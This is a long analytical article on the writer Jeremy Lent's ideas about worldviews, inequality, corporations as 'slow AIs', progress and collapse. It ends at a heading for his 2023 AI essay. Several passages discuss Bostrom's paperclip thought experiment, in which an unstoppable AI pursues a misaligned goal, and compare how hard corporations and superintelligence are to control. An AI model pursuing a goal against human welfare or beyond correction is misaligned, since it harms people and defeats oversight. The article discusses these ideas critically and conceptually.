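# Jeremy Lent on artificial intelligence, the metacrisis and civilizational collapse

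## From internet executive to historian of worldviews: Lent's work up to 2017

Jeremy Lent (born 1960) is a British-born author, living in California, who writes about the cultural origins of the ecological crisis. His central claim is that Western civilization, and the global economy that grew out of it, rests on a view of human beings as separate from nature, and that this view is leading the world towards collapse. He developed the argument first in a novel, *Requiem of the Human Soul* (2009), and then in a long history of ideas, *The Patterning Instinct* (2017). He has since extended it to corporations, which he regards as a misaligned artificial intelligence already in operation, and to AI in the ordinary sense.

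Writers who share Lent's outlook use *metacrisis* to mean a set of linked crises (inequality, runaway technology, climate breakdown, ecological destruction) that they trace to shared causes. Lent aims much of his criticism at two beliefs common in the technology industry: *transhumanism*, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds, and *techno-utopianism*, the belief that technical progress will by itself solve humanity's main problems. The two beliefs have shared origins. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces today's "up wing" politics, which promises escape from natural constraints, back to early transhumanist thought. In his later work, Lent takes up the *alignment problem*, which is how to make a powerful AI pursue goals compatible with human welfare.

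Lent came to these subjects late. He grew up in London, read English literature at Cambridge, moved to the United States in 1981 and took an MBA at the University of Chicago. In 1996 he founded NextCard. According to IAI's *Jeremy Lent*, it was the first company to let people apply for a credit card over the internet and get an answer in real time. He took the company public as its chief executive and chairman. Then his first wife became seriously ill, he left to look after her, and the company collapsed. In Fabian's *The Next Civilization, with Jeremy Lent*, he recalls that these losses made him ask where people's ideas of a meaningful life come from. He began to study the question systematically around 2005 and later founded the Liology Institute, a nonprofit whose name joins the English "-ology" to *li*, a Chinese word for the principles by which things organize themselves.

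### *Requiem of the Human Soul*

Lent's novel *Requiem of the Human Soul* takes place in the late 22nd century, when most people are genetically enhanced "d-humans". The unenhanced minority, called Primals, are mostly the global poor. According to ReadingGroupGuides, the United Nations is about to adopt a Proposal for the Extinction of the Primal Species, and a schoolteacher named Eusebio Franklin has to argue against it at a special hearing. Eusebio comes from a small Humanist community that has avoided enhancement. The d-humans' prosecutor, Harry Shields, bases his case on ordinary humans' historical treatment of indigenous peoples, other species and the environment. Yusef, a member of a religious resistance that believes genetic optimization cuts people off from God, presses Eusebio to set off a nuclear bomb hidden in the UN building.

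Lent gives the d-humans a strong case. They seem happy, healthy and purposeful, and Foreword Reviews' *Requiem of the Human Soul* recounts that Eusebio's own counsel tells him most Primals are illiterate, starving and diseased. Eusebio's wife has died of ovarian cancer, a disease the d-humans removed from their genome long ago. Enhancement works in the novel, but only for those who can pay. The objection to transhumanism that emerges from the plot is that this difference in wealth becomes a difference in kind, and the better-off kind then sits in judgment on the other.

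Four magazine articles in the story, each set about a generation after the last, show public morality on genetic engineering drifting until extinction becomes a respectable proposal, without anyone having to choose that outcome. Eusebio's arguments at the hearing keep failing because, as he comes to see, humans had always been in charge and had never needed to justify their belief that they were more special than other creatures. The d-humans treat Primals roughly as people today treat animals, and he struggles to explain why this is wrong if people's treatment of animals is not.

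A novelist can choose any outcome, but the step from unequal access to planned extinction is the least plausible one in the story, since rich societies have generally neglected the poor without passing laws to eliminate them. Lent implicitly answers this objection with colonial history, and he dedicated the book to Chief Joseph, the Nez Perce leader.

One character, the Nobel laureate Dr Schumacher, sees human history as a process in which the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and abstraction, increasingly dominates the rest of consciousness. A question in the book's discussion guide is whether artificial intelligence and transhumanism continue that trend. Lent set out to examine Schumacher's thesis in a non-fiction book, and his research led to *The Patterning Instinct*.

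### The argument of *The Patterning Instinct*

Lent's method, which he calls "cognitive history", starts from the claim that humans instinctively look for meaning in what goes on around them. In Handel's *Q & A With Jeremy Lent, Author of “The Patterning Instinct”*, he describes this instinct as centred in the prefrontal cortex. A baby hears a jumble of sounds and, without lessons, picks out the patterns of her native language. Applied to larger questions, the same instinct leads every culture to its own account of the universe, with its own myths, rituals and values.

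People cannot grasp anything as large as the universe directly, so they use metaphors from bodily experience, in which light is better than dark and warm is better than cold. Some of these become *root metaphors*, images through which a culture understands the world and forms its values. Foragers, in Lent's account, saw nature as a giving parent. Farmers found nature less generous and imagined a hierarchy of gods. Over time people come to take a root metaphor for fact and draw conclusions from it, which Lent calls its entailments.

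The entailments include values. In Jensen's *Interview of Jeremy Lent* (2017), Lent imagines different people seeing an antelope. A forager sees possible food but also a kindred spirit, and performs a ritual if he kills it. A farmer sees a threat to his crops and thinks about the fence. A follower of the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins sees a marvellously complicated machine. Each acts on what he sees, and these actions accumulate over centuries. So the book's thesis, as Lent told Handel, is that "culture shapes values, and those values shape history."

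The case that matters most to Lent runs from Greek philosophy to the modern economy. Plato divided the universe into a perfect, eternal realm and a corrupt material one, and likewise divided the person into a reasoning soul and a body that imprisons it. The Bible added a God who grants humankind dominion over nature. Two new metaphors built on these ideas in the 17th century, among them the conquest of nature. Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher of science, wrote in his *Novum Organum* (1620) that the noblest ambition was to extend human dominion over the universe, and he had human welfare in mind. Lent concedes that a struggle against nature sounds heroic if nature is what makes you ill.

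The other was the machine. René Descartes held that only humans think and that everything else is mere matter. SolTech Designs' *Jeremy Lent on China* reproduces a passage from the book in which Descartes recognizes no difference between the machines craftsmen make and the bodies nature makes. On Lent's reading, Descartes thought an animal's scream during vivisection meant no more than the sound of a piano key.

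If nature is a machine with no inner life, nothing in it has a claim on anyone, and if humans are meant to master it, all that matters is how they can use it. Together, these two ideas reduce nature to a resource. Lent finds this reasoning in proposals for geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, and even among conservationists who speak of "ecosystem services" and defend the oceans by their contribution to GDP. In a later essay, *Nature Is a Jazz Band, Not a Machine*, Lent (2021) quotes Rex Tillerson, the former head of ExxonMobil, calling climate change an engineering problem with engineering solutions. Seeing nature as a machine tends to lead people to treat it as a resource, but it does not have to, since someone can believe that a whale is an intricate mechanism and still want it left alone.

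Lent argues that Chinese philosophers, by contrast, never made Plato's split. They pictured the cosmos as a harmonic web in which every action affects the whole, and their word for mind, *xin*, literally means heart. A wise life aimed to harmonize with nature, and they would have found the idea of conquering it absurd. Lent gives special weight to the Neo-Confucians of the Song dynasty (960–1279), who combined Confucian, Taoist and Buddhist ideas into one system. He sees their concept of *li* as an early version of what systems science now studies, the way the parts of a complex whole organize one another.

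He thinks history supports this contrast. In the 15th century, China was well ahead of Europe in technology. Its fleets sailed to India, Arabia and Africa, but mainly for prestige and trade. When Europeans reached distant lands, they enslaved the inhabitants and plundered the raw materials. Rising Up With Sonali quotes the book's claim that an obsession with exploiting resources regardless of the consequences was "unique to the European mindset".

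### Do ideas drive history?

A materialist historian can tell most of this story without the metaphors. The journalist Brendan Montague, editor of *The Ecologist*, is sympathetic to systems thinking and expected to be won over, but in *Beating the system* he prefers the archaeologist Ian Morris, whose *Why the West Rules – For Now* (2010) starts from the premise that people in large numbers behave much the same everywhere and that geography produces the regional differences. Morris argues that Europeans reached the Americas first largely because the Atlantic is narrower than the Pacific. On industrialization, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest regions of China and Europe had similar living standards until well into the 18th century, and that Britain then pulled ahead with the help of accessible coal and of land in the Americas. Neither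 explanation involves Descartes, and Montague complains that Lent never convincingly shows why the Industrial Revolution needed Descartes and could not have happened among Neo-Confucians.

China's environmental history is even more awkward for Lent, because he associates the metaphor of harmony with China. Mark Elvin, in *The Retreat of the Elephants* (2004), showed that wild elephants once ranged over much of the country and now survive only in a corner of the southwest. Over some three thousand years, farmers and loggers cleared the forests where the elephants lived. Most of that clearing took place before Europeans had any influence on China, and under the same dynasties whose philosophers wrote about living in accord with nature. Elvin concluded that Chinese ideas about nature explain little of what the Chinese did to it. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan had pointed to the same gap between attitude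 and behaviour in both China and Europe in 1968. Ming China also pursued conquest in the era of its great voyages, occupying Vietnam from 1407 to 1427.

Blanks reviewed the book, in a piece also titled *The Patterning Instinct*, for a journal of big history, the field that treats the human past as part of the history of the cosmos. He admires the book's range but thinks its starkest comparisons between East and West would not survive close scrutiny. Lent himself warned Fabian against idealizing East Asia, which he called patriarchal, hierarchical and largely built on empire. Lent could also say that felling trees to feed a growing population differs from pursuing growth without limit. That distinction is fair, but it is one of degree, and the claim that heedless exploitation was uniquely European does not hold.

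Lent's own evidence also suggests that a benign metaphor for nature is not enough to protect it. Foragers who thought of nature as a loving parent wiped out large animals wherever they migrated. He cites the loss of 23 of 24 such species in Australia, 33 of 45 genera in North America and 46 of 58 in South America. He attributes the losses to a mismatch between human power and human awareness of its effects.

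Lent replies to the materialists that ideas and material conditions shape each other. Institute for New Economic Thinking's *This Take on Humanity’s Future Might Blow Your Mindset* calls this a reciprocal feedback loop, and Blanks counts it among the book's strengths, since purely materialist histories often miss how ideas affect material conditions. In one of Lent's examples, the material change comes first. Farming created chiefs, people prostrated themselves before the chiefs, and so they came to imagine gods who expected the same treatment. When Derrick Jensen suggested that a people who turn their forests into warships will defeat a people who live in theirs, Lent agreed that this was how a few European countries came to dominate the world. By this explanation, the conquerors' worldview spread because of their military advantage.

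This answers the charge that Lent thinks ideas develop independently of circumstances. It leaves open how much influence ideas have relative to circumstances, since a feedback loop is compatible with almost any balance between the two. Yet his practical advice requires ideas to come first. He told Handel that society is like a town purifying its water downstream of a polluting factory, and that the factory is the worldview. In a feedback loop, no factor comes before all the others, so a reformer might do as well to start with property law or the price of coal.

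A more modest version of the thesis holds up better. Lent separates how climate change came about from why it is so hard to halt. It came about, like the extinctions, because people did not know what they were doing. But governments have acknowledged the danger since the 1990s, so ignorance no longer explains the delay. Lent points instead to the demand for endless growth, the frenzy of consumption and the power of corporations that chase short-term profit. Values plausibly matter here, though a materialist would point out that corporate power depends on money and institutions at least as much as on metaphor.

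### The Technosplit

*The Patterning Instinct* ends with three futures that Lent considers possible. One is the collapse of global civilization. Another is a transformation of values that lets people and the rest of life flourish together, an idea he later developed as ecocivilization. The third, which he calls the *Technosplit*, lies between these two, with a technologically enhanced elite separating from the rest of humanity. New Republic of the Heart, which hosted a conversation with him in June 2017, reported that he thought the Technosplit more likely than collapse.

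Lent thinks the causes are mostly in place already. His essay *Technosplit* (2017) opens with the inequality of the time, when eight men owned as much as the poorer half of the world, and the wealthy countries, with under a fifth of its population, consumed 86% of its goods and services. In its scenario, climate breakdown makes clean water and reliable food scarce, while genetic enhancement and AI go to those who can afford them. The affluent, perhaps as many as a billion people, withdraw into fortress communities while other societies collapse around them. If parents can also buy genetic advantages that their children inherit, the division becomes biological. The blurb for a talk Lent gave that September, reposted in Integral Postmetaphysical Nonduality's *The morality of genetic human enhancement* (2017), mentions two separate species and refers back to the novel. It also names the moral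 drift in the novel's magazine articles "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation takes as normal whatever it grew up with.

The social half of this scenario needs little more than for present trends to continue. The biological half would also need genetic engineering to improve complex traits reliably and the two populations to stop having children together, and figures on wealth have no bearing on either. Techno-optimists would add that new technologies get cheaper, as mobile phones did. Lent answers that billions of people are barely surviving and have no realistic chance of access. His answer is more persuasive for treatments that depend on clinics and specialists, or for safe land and water, than for anything that runs on a phone.

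He told Fabian that a Technosplit would be the greatest moral crime humanity had ever committed. He would judge it this way even if the technology did everything its makers promised, because his standard is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives every person a claim to dignity, enough food and an education. In his view, no amount of flourishing inside the fortress cancels the claims of those outside. A transhumanist who adds up benefits across centuries might accept the trade, but Lent rejects that kind of calculation. He also suspects that the prospect of a Technosplit already does harm, since people who quietly expect to be all right have less reason to prevent the worst. His only evidence for this is the mood he observes in places like Silicon Valley, near his home.

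Whether "crime" is the right word depends on how the fortunate became safe. If they merely prospered while others suffered, they would be at fault for failing to help. Lent borrows a harsher image, of people in a gilded lifeboat who kick everyone else off. His consumption figures give it some support, because those best placed to escape the damage live in the countries that have consumed the most.

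## Corporations as runaway intelligence, and the disputes over progress and collapse, 2017 to 2019

A few months after *The Patterning Instinct* came out, Lent turned to artificial intelligence. Stephen Hawking had just warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and Elon Musk had founded a company to keep humans ahead of it. Lent replied in *AI Has Already Taken Over. It's Called the Corporation* (2017) that such warnings were misdirected, because people had created such a force, the corporation, centuries earlier. Common Dreams (2017) and other political sites published the essay that December.

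### The paperclip machine and the corporation

Lent takes his model of a runaway AI from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making paperclips. The machine isn't hostile to people, but its goal doesn't take them into account, and since nobody can stop it, it turns the whole earth into a paperclip factory.

In Lent's version, shareholder returns take the place of paperclips. He writes that a corporation has no empathy and would be a sociopath if it really were a person, as the law treats it. It is more powerful than any human being, since it can build factories where unions are weakest and polluting plants where the law is laxest, while governments compete to attract it. It has no natural lifespan, and nobody can send it to prison. He accuses Nestlé, one of his examples, of buying control of rural groundwater to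 sell in bottles and leaving local people to pay for the clean-up.

The goal is less fixed than this suggests. American law gives directors wide discretion, and the Supreme Court observed in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. The doctrine that managers should serve shareholders alone became orthodox only in the 1970s and 1980s. Managers who neglect returns may still lose their jobs, but that pressure comes from rules and expectations that people have changed within living memory. Corporate immortality is also mostly theoretical. Lent's own company, NextCard, lasted less than ten years, and a 2015 study by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues of some 25,000 listed North American companies found that a typical one had about an even chance of disappearing within a decade, often through a merger.

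### The legal history and the 69 economies

In Lent's account, the first corporate charters limited investors' losses to the money they had put in, to encourage risky voyages to Asia. Investors who could gain more than they could lose became reckless. Frauds and a market crash followed, and England temporarily banned corporations in 1720. The founders of the United States knew this history and kept charters narrow. Industrialists then exploited the disorder of the Civil War to widen them, and in 1886 the Supreme Court made corporations "persons" under the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress had written to protect former slaves.

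The events in England happened in a different order. Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, while share prices were still high, and the crash came that autumn. The Act barred promoters from running companies as corporations without a royal charter or an Act of Parliament. Chartered corporations carried on, including the South Sea Company, which had supported the law because it hampered companies competing for investors' money.

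The 1886 case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, was a tax dispute. The justices ruled that California's assessors had wrongly included fences in the value of the railroad's property, and they decided nothing about the Fourteenth Amendment. The statement about personhood comes from the court reporter's summary. He wrote that Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers before they began that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the amendment's guarantee of equal protection covered corporations, because all the justices thought it did. The summary had no legal force, but within a few years the Court was treating the matter as settled. Lent is right about the result, but the actual history arguably suits his theme of unintended consequences better than his own account does, because so large a principle entered the law without argument or a ruling.

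The ZNetwork copy of the essay attributes to Abraham Lincoln a prophecy, made shortly before his death, that "corporations have been enthroned" and that the republic will be destroyed. Lincoln's secretary John Nicolay called the passage a forgery, and the standard edition of Lincoln's works omits it. The Resilience copy quotes Rutherford Hayes lamenting government "of corporations, by corporations, and for corporations". Hayes did write that in his diary in 1888, seven years after leaving the presidency.

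Lent's most striking statistic, which he repeated in 2018 and 2019, is that 69 of the world's 100 largest economies are corporations. It comes from the campaign group Global Justice Now, which ranked companies by their sales and countries by their governments' revenue. Walmart came tenth, just ahead of Spain, although Spain's economy was more than twice as large as Walmart's sales. Government revenue matters for bargaining power, but it doesn't measure the size of an economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the value that each producer adds, so the fair comparison is with a company's value added, meaning its sales minus what it paid other firms for supplies. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman made that comparison with figures for 2000 and found 37 corporations in the top hundred and only two in the top fifty.

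### Stross, Chiang and the objection from human speed

Two science fiction writers made similar arguments by the end of the same month. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discussed Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a brilliant machine would never question whether this was a good idea. Then he realized that machines without insight already surround us, and that "we just call them corporations". Charles Stross made much the same argument to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). Referring to the "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations", he dated the invention of AI to between 1553 and 1844, in a passage that Boucher copied into *Notes from Charles Stross, “Dude, you broke the future,” talk*.

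Stross and Chiang have different purposes from Lent's. Lent blames the corporation's legal form and wants to rewrite it. Stross uses the history of corporations to forecast what new technology will do, and he worries that regulators fall under the influence of the industries they oversee or lag behind the technology. Chiang wants to explain why technology magnates fear AI. He thinks they imagine it as ruthless because they succeeded by being ruthless, and Stross agrees, according to Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017). Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), recognized this as an argument from projection, the unconscious habit of attributing one's own traits to others. Such an argument cannot settle whether the danger is real, because a fear that comes from projection can still be correct. The fear also predates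 the magnates. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue a purpose slightly different from the one their makers intended.

A more serious difficulty for all three writers is that a corporation thinks with human brains. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separates the collective intelligence of large groups from intelligence that is much faster than a human's or better in quality. A company with 100,000 employees can run thousands of projects at once. But as Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, pointed out in 2018, its best idea is still one that somebody in it had, and it cannot think faster than its staff. Its dependence on people also makes it controllable. Employees leak documents, strike and resign, courts can read its emails, and its regulators are about as clever as its managers. A reader in MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* (2018)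 added that companies have to respond to customers, competitors and the rest of society, whereas the paperclip machine ignores everything except its goal.

Perhaps no corporation has come closer to Lent's description than the East India Company, which ruled much of India with a private army larger than Britain's. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, took over its territories in 1858 and dissolved it in 1874. The state thus regained control even of a corporation with an army, but this took a century, during which millions of people died in famines. A superintelligence working at machine speed might not leave people that long to correct the mistake.

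Chiang anticipated part of this objection. He granted that the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but said that capitalism does not reward them for using it. This is the strongest part of the analogy. A manager who turns down profitable harm may be replaced by one who accepts it, so an organization full of decent people can do things that few of them would choose. That is good evidence that a badly chosen goal can do great damage without malice, but poor evidence about how a superintelligence would behave or how anyone could stop it. It also does not support Lent's claim that the AI theorists are looking in the wrong place, because if people struggle to control an optimizer that is slow, leaky and staffed by humans, they have more reason to worry about a fast one.

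Questions about AI ethics can also be useful for examining organizations. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, passes on Ton Zijlstra's comment that debates on AI ethics tend to push these questions into the future, when they already apply to organizations. Many people would object to an AI that intruded on their privacy or narrowed their choices in ways they accept from a company.

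Lent wants governments to grant charters only to corporations that adopt a "triple bottom line" of social, environmental and financial results, and he imagines shareholders suing whenever a company breaks its own standards. As a start, he points to worker-owned cooperatives and to B Corp certification, a voluntary standard of social and environmental performance that more than 2,000 companies then held. But he has just said that corporations have "literally taken over the world" and can dictate terms to virtually any country. If so, no legislature is free to pass such a law. He also relies on shareholders to enforce the standards, even though the pursuit of their returns causes the harm he wants to prevent.

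Lent's remedies make sense only if his diagnosis is too strong, and there is evidence that it is. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although the companies that made them initially resisted. Governments have done far worse with fossil fuels, where the industry is bigger and substitutes were slower to arrive. Corporate power therefore varies with the industry and the available substitutes, so reform can sometimes succeed. Lent seems to have thought that both reform and revolution had a role. In *Five Ways to Curb the Power of Corporations and Billionaires* (2019), he proposed measures that would leave global capitalism intact, but held that only a complete transformation of the economy would ultimately be enough.

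### The argument with Steven Pinker over progress

Anyone who says that corporations are devouring humanity has to explain why people live longer than ever. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses 75 graphs to argue that reason, science and humanism have made life better almost everywhere. Lent answered in May 2018 with "Steven Pinker's Ideas About Progress Are Fatally Flawed", which has eight graphs. The magazine *Tikkun* printed it with an essay by Charles Eisenstein under the title *What's Wrong With Western 'Progress'* (2018).

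Lent concedes that the evidence of falling violence and of gains in health, longevity, education and human rights is "incontrovertible". Cato Unbound's *The World Is Indeed Improving* (2021) reports that battle deaths fell from 23 per 100,000 people in 1953 to just over 1 in 2016, and that homicides fell from 6.4 to 5.3 per 100,000 between 1990 and 2016. Pinker's graph of extreme poverty, which shows a fall from 94% of humanity in 1820 to about 10%, is more disputed. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked it, as Why Evolution Is True's *Is the world really getting poorer* (2019) recounts. Estimates for the 19th century are rough, and a higher poverty line gives a less favorable picture, though the share of people in poverty has still fallen.

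Lent's main complaint is that Pinker counts the benefits and leaves out the damage. He opens with a 2017 warning signed by more than 15,000 scientists from 184 countries, and reproduces their graphs of rising carbon dioxide emissions, shrinking supplies of fresh water per person and spreading dead zones in the oceans. He also cites the WWF's index of vertebrate populations, which had fallen 58% since 1970, and 81% in fresh water. Lent wrongly reads this to mean that only one bird or fish remains for every five that lived in a river or lake in 1970. The index averages the percentage change across thousands of monitored populations, so the collapse of a small one counts as much as that of a large one. Brian Leung and colleagues showed in 2020 that fewer than 3% of the populations accounted for the average decline, and that the rest had no clear global trend. Lent sets the loss against a 22-fold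 rise in world GDP, but that figure isn't adjusted for inflation, and the real increase was about fourfold.

The dispute over inequality concerns the economist Branko Milanović's "elephant graph", which plots percentage income growth between 1988 and 2008 and shows most of the world's poor doing about as well as the richest 1%. Lent replots it in dollars, using calculations by the Oxfam economist Muheed Jamaldeen, and finds that the top 1% gained nearly 65 times as much as the poorest half. He points out that a 10% raise is worth $20,000 a year to an executive on $200,000 and 25 cents a day to someone living on $2.50. Both graphs are correct, since the ratios between rich and poor countries narrowed while the gaps in dollars widened. Lent therefore goes too far when he calls the original graph "virtually meaningless" and says that inequality is not decreasing at all. But the dollar gaps matter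 to his argument, because money buys political influence and protection in a collapse.

He also objects to GDP as a measure of welfare, because the cost of cleaning up an oil spill raises it. He prefers the Genuine Progress Indicator, which subtracts things like pollution, crime and lost forest and adds housework and volunteering. Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues (2013) estimated it for 17 countries with just over half the world's people, and found that it peaked per head in 1978. Lent thinks this refutes Pinker's claim that GDP correlates with every indicator of human flourishing. But world life expectancy rose by about ten years over the next four decades. An index that falls while people are living longer mostly reflects harm that will be felt later. Its fall is a good reason to worry about the future, but weak evidence that people's lives didn't improve.

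Lent's best argument is about the causes of progress. Pinker credits much of the gain in health to economic growth, relying on the Preston curve, which shows that people in richer countries live longer. Wolfgang Lutz and Endale Kebede (2018) found that average schooling explains rising life expectancy better than income does. Growth still plays a part because schools cost money, but a government with a fixed budget would do well to spend more of it on education. Lent argues similarly about moral progress. Pinker has a graph of declining internet searches for racist, sexist and homophobic jokes, and Lent credits that decline to people like the suffragette Emmeline Pankhurst, whom the moderates of her day found as tiresome as Pinker finds today's activists. Lent wants to separate human progress from free-market capitalism, and these arguments do that better than the wildlife figures.

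In January 2019 Pinker published *Enlightenment Wars*, a long reply to his critics. He lists Lent's article among the reviews but doesn't respond to it by name, though he addresses several of the same points. Pinker says that progress does not mean that everything improves for everyone, and that changing a definition may move a trend line up or down without turning a rise into a fall. He accepts that many human gains harmed the planet, and that "perhaps" he should have plotted biodiversity and fresh water. But he cites the Environmental Performance Index, which had improved in 178 of 180 countries over a decade. That index includes household air and drinking water along with ecosystems, so a country's score can rise while its wildlife declines.

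The concession does not answer Lent's central objection. Pinker's graphs record what people have gained so far, but Lent is asking whether those gains have come from depleting the resources that sustain them, which a graph of life expectancy cannot show. Pinker has not changed his general view. *Pinker and Tupy tout worldwide progress, espouse an objective morality* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) discusses an article in which he and Marian Tupy restated the case for progress. His confidence about AI has held up less well. In the 2019 reply he called a general AI that displaces humans a "sci-fi fantasy" and complained that neural networks could not paraphrase sentences or answer questions about them, both of which they now do routinely.

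### The argument with Jem Bendell over collapse

Lent was on the optimistic side of his next dispute. Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria, had argued in *Deep Adaptation* (2018) that climate change makes the near-term collapse of society inevitable. By collapse he means an uneven end to people's present ways of getting food, shelter, security and meaning. He infers from the accelerating rise in sea level that the climate is changing nonlinearly, which suggests to him that warming has begun to feed on itself and is beyond human control. He expects disrupted weather to ruin harvests, and so argues that people should prepare for collapse while still cutting emissions.

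The step from acceleration to loss of control is the weak one. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly to heat, so sea level rise can accelerate without runaway feedback. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since concluded that warming would roughly stop once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Much damage would still remain, and governments may not reach net zero.

Lent replied in April 2019 with "What Will You Say to Your Grandchildren?", which MAHB (2019), an environmental network based at Stanford, reposted. He accepted the grim assessment, and thought even a Green New Deal would fall short because it leaves the economy dependent on growth. But he called the attention to preparing for doom dangerously flawed, because it could draw effort away from political change and so bring the collapse about. Bendell had compared society to a patient with terminal cancer, for whom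 false hope is cruel. Lent answered that doctors know the odds from thousands of earlier patients, whereas there has been only one global civilization. He drew hope from research suggesting that nonviolent movements always succeed once 3.5% of a population commits to them. But Erica Chenoweth, the political scientist behind that figure, later pointed to exceptions, and had derived it mainly from campaigns to topple governments or win independence, which are different tasks from replacing an economic system.

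Bendell went through the article paragraph by paragraph on Resilience. He called the charge of defeatism conjecture. He said his students had become more radical after they accepted that collapse was coming, some people had left their jobs to become activists, and several leading organizers of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion thought collapse likely or inevitable. In his experience, despair can free people from old ideas of what is sensible. He called Lent's hopes for an ecological civilization a "fairytale" and his argument "green positivity", a way of choosing beliefs for the comfort they give. He also admitted that "inevitable" was closer than "likely" to his "felt reality".

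In *Our Actions Create the Future* (2019), Lent pointed out that Bendell's paper moves between "likely" and "inevitable", and that at the crucial point Bendell writes that he has *chosen* to read the evidence as pointing to inevitable collapse. Lent thinks collapse is possible and perhaps likely, but not certain, because climate and society are both complex systems in which small causes can have large effects. In society, the feedback between ideas and material conditions that he described in *The Patterning Instinct* adds to the uncertainty. The outcome could be collapse, the Technosplit or a new ecological worldview, and people's choices help to decide which.

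Lent is right about Bendell's paper, but he infers too much from complexity. We can forecast that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't forecast its weather on a particular day next July. A chaotic system can still have a predictable direction, so complexity alone doesn't justify Lent's claim that the belief in inevitable collapse is "categorically wrong". The unpredictability he attributes to these systems also counts against his own confident forecast, in the same article, that technical and economic fixes could not avert disaster without a change in human identity, even if they cut carbon in time.

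Lent and Bendell agree on more than their tone suggests. Lent was willing to "give up on" the present civilization if something better replaced it in an orderly way, because an uncontrolled collapse would bring unprecedented death and suffering. Bendell's revised paper of 2020 describes his movement as people who think collapse "likely, inevitable or already unfolding", a description broad enough to include Lent. They still differed over how believing in collapse affects people. Resilience's *Toward radical responses to polycrisis* (2022), a later defence of Deep Adaptation, cites a wave of bold activism and relief work in southern India as evidence that the belief need not cause apathy. These cases show that it does not always do so, but they come from people who joined a movement and would not include those who heard the same message and gave up.

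## Two kinds of intelligence and the alignment problem, 2021 to 2023

In 2017 Lent called the warnings about superintelligent AI misdirected. By June 2023 he was repeating them, though he thought most people working on the problem had misunderstood intelligence. His reasons come from *The Web of Meaning* (2021), the sequel to *The Patterning Instinct*. In the sequel he offers a view of mind and life to replace the picture of nature as a machine.

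### Mind and life in *The Web of Meaning*

Much of the book concerns *reductionism*, explaining a thing by its parts. Lent accepts it as a method. In August 2021 he told Matthew Segall, a philosopher at the California Institute of Integral Studies, that the method had answered so many questions that some scientists came to think it could explain everything and no other kind of explanation was valid. He calls this belief "ontological reductionism" and considers it about as big a leap of faith as believing that God made the universe in six days.

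Lent prefers to start from *emergence*, in which many interacting parts produce a pattern that nobody could understand from the parts alone. His example in Love and Philosophy's *Pattern, Meaning and Integration with author Jeremy Lent* (2024) is a moving human body, in which some 40 trillion cells interact and the result looks simple and elegant. He thinks life, consciousness and meaning are emergent.

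It is hard to find a scientist who holds the reductionist doctrine Lent rejects. Richard Dawkins, his main target in Resilience's *The Dangerous Delusions of Richard Dawkins* (2017), had already disowned it in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Dawkins wrote there that we explain a car by its cylinders and spark plugs, and that an answer in terms of fundamental particles would be obscurantist. Lent himself can sound more reductionist than that. In a mostly admiring review, *Jeremy Lent's The Web of Meaning*, Dyer (2021) objected to his description of living beings as "patterns of energy flows".

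Lent's view of the mind draws on *enactivism*, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivists hold that a mind is something a living body does as it deals with its surroundings, rather than a program in the brain that builds a model of the world outside. A favourite example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food only because some organism needs it, so its meaning depends on both the organism and the environment. Thompson (2018) explains in *Evolving Enactivism* that supporters of embodied cognitive science think the body both influences thinking and forms part of it. Almost everyone accepts the first claim, since hunger affects decisions, but the second is controversial.

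Lent then moves to ethics. He told Segall that value began with the first protocells, which had to "make value judgments" about which molecules would help them survive. He ends with Albert Schweitzer's reverence for life and the principle that destroying life's richness is inherently wrong. But a cell's preferences concern its own survival, and what is good for a parasite is bad for its host. Biology can explain why each organism favours itself, but people need a further reason to value all organisms.

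Enactivism also underlies Lent's objection to treating the brain as a computer. You can move a file from one laptop to another and lose nothing, because software is separate from hardware. In his essay on Dawkins, Lent argues that living things have no such division. A neuron's physical makeup is part of how it processes information, so there is no program to copy, and technologists who hope to upload their minds are, in his view, chasing an illusion. A group that included psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers also looked for a replacement for the metaphor in *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022).

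The usual opponents of this view are *functionalists*, who hold that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. Their position doesn't require the brain to have separate software. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that responded to their neighbours in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would stay the same, and it is hard to say at which operation the mind would disappear. An enactivist can reply that the replacements would also have to reproduce hormones, metabolism and the rest of the body's chemistry, which might amount to building another living thing. Enactivism and functionalism may be closer than they seem, and in a 2025 dissertation Goncalves questions the common assumption that they are incompatible. Lent has good evidence that human minds depend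 in detail on human bodies, but this doesn't show that no other material could support a mind.

### The argument of the 2023 essay

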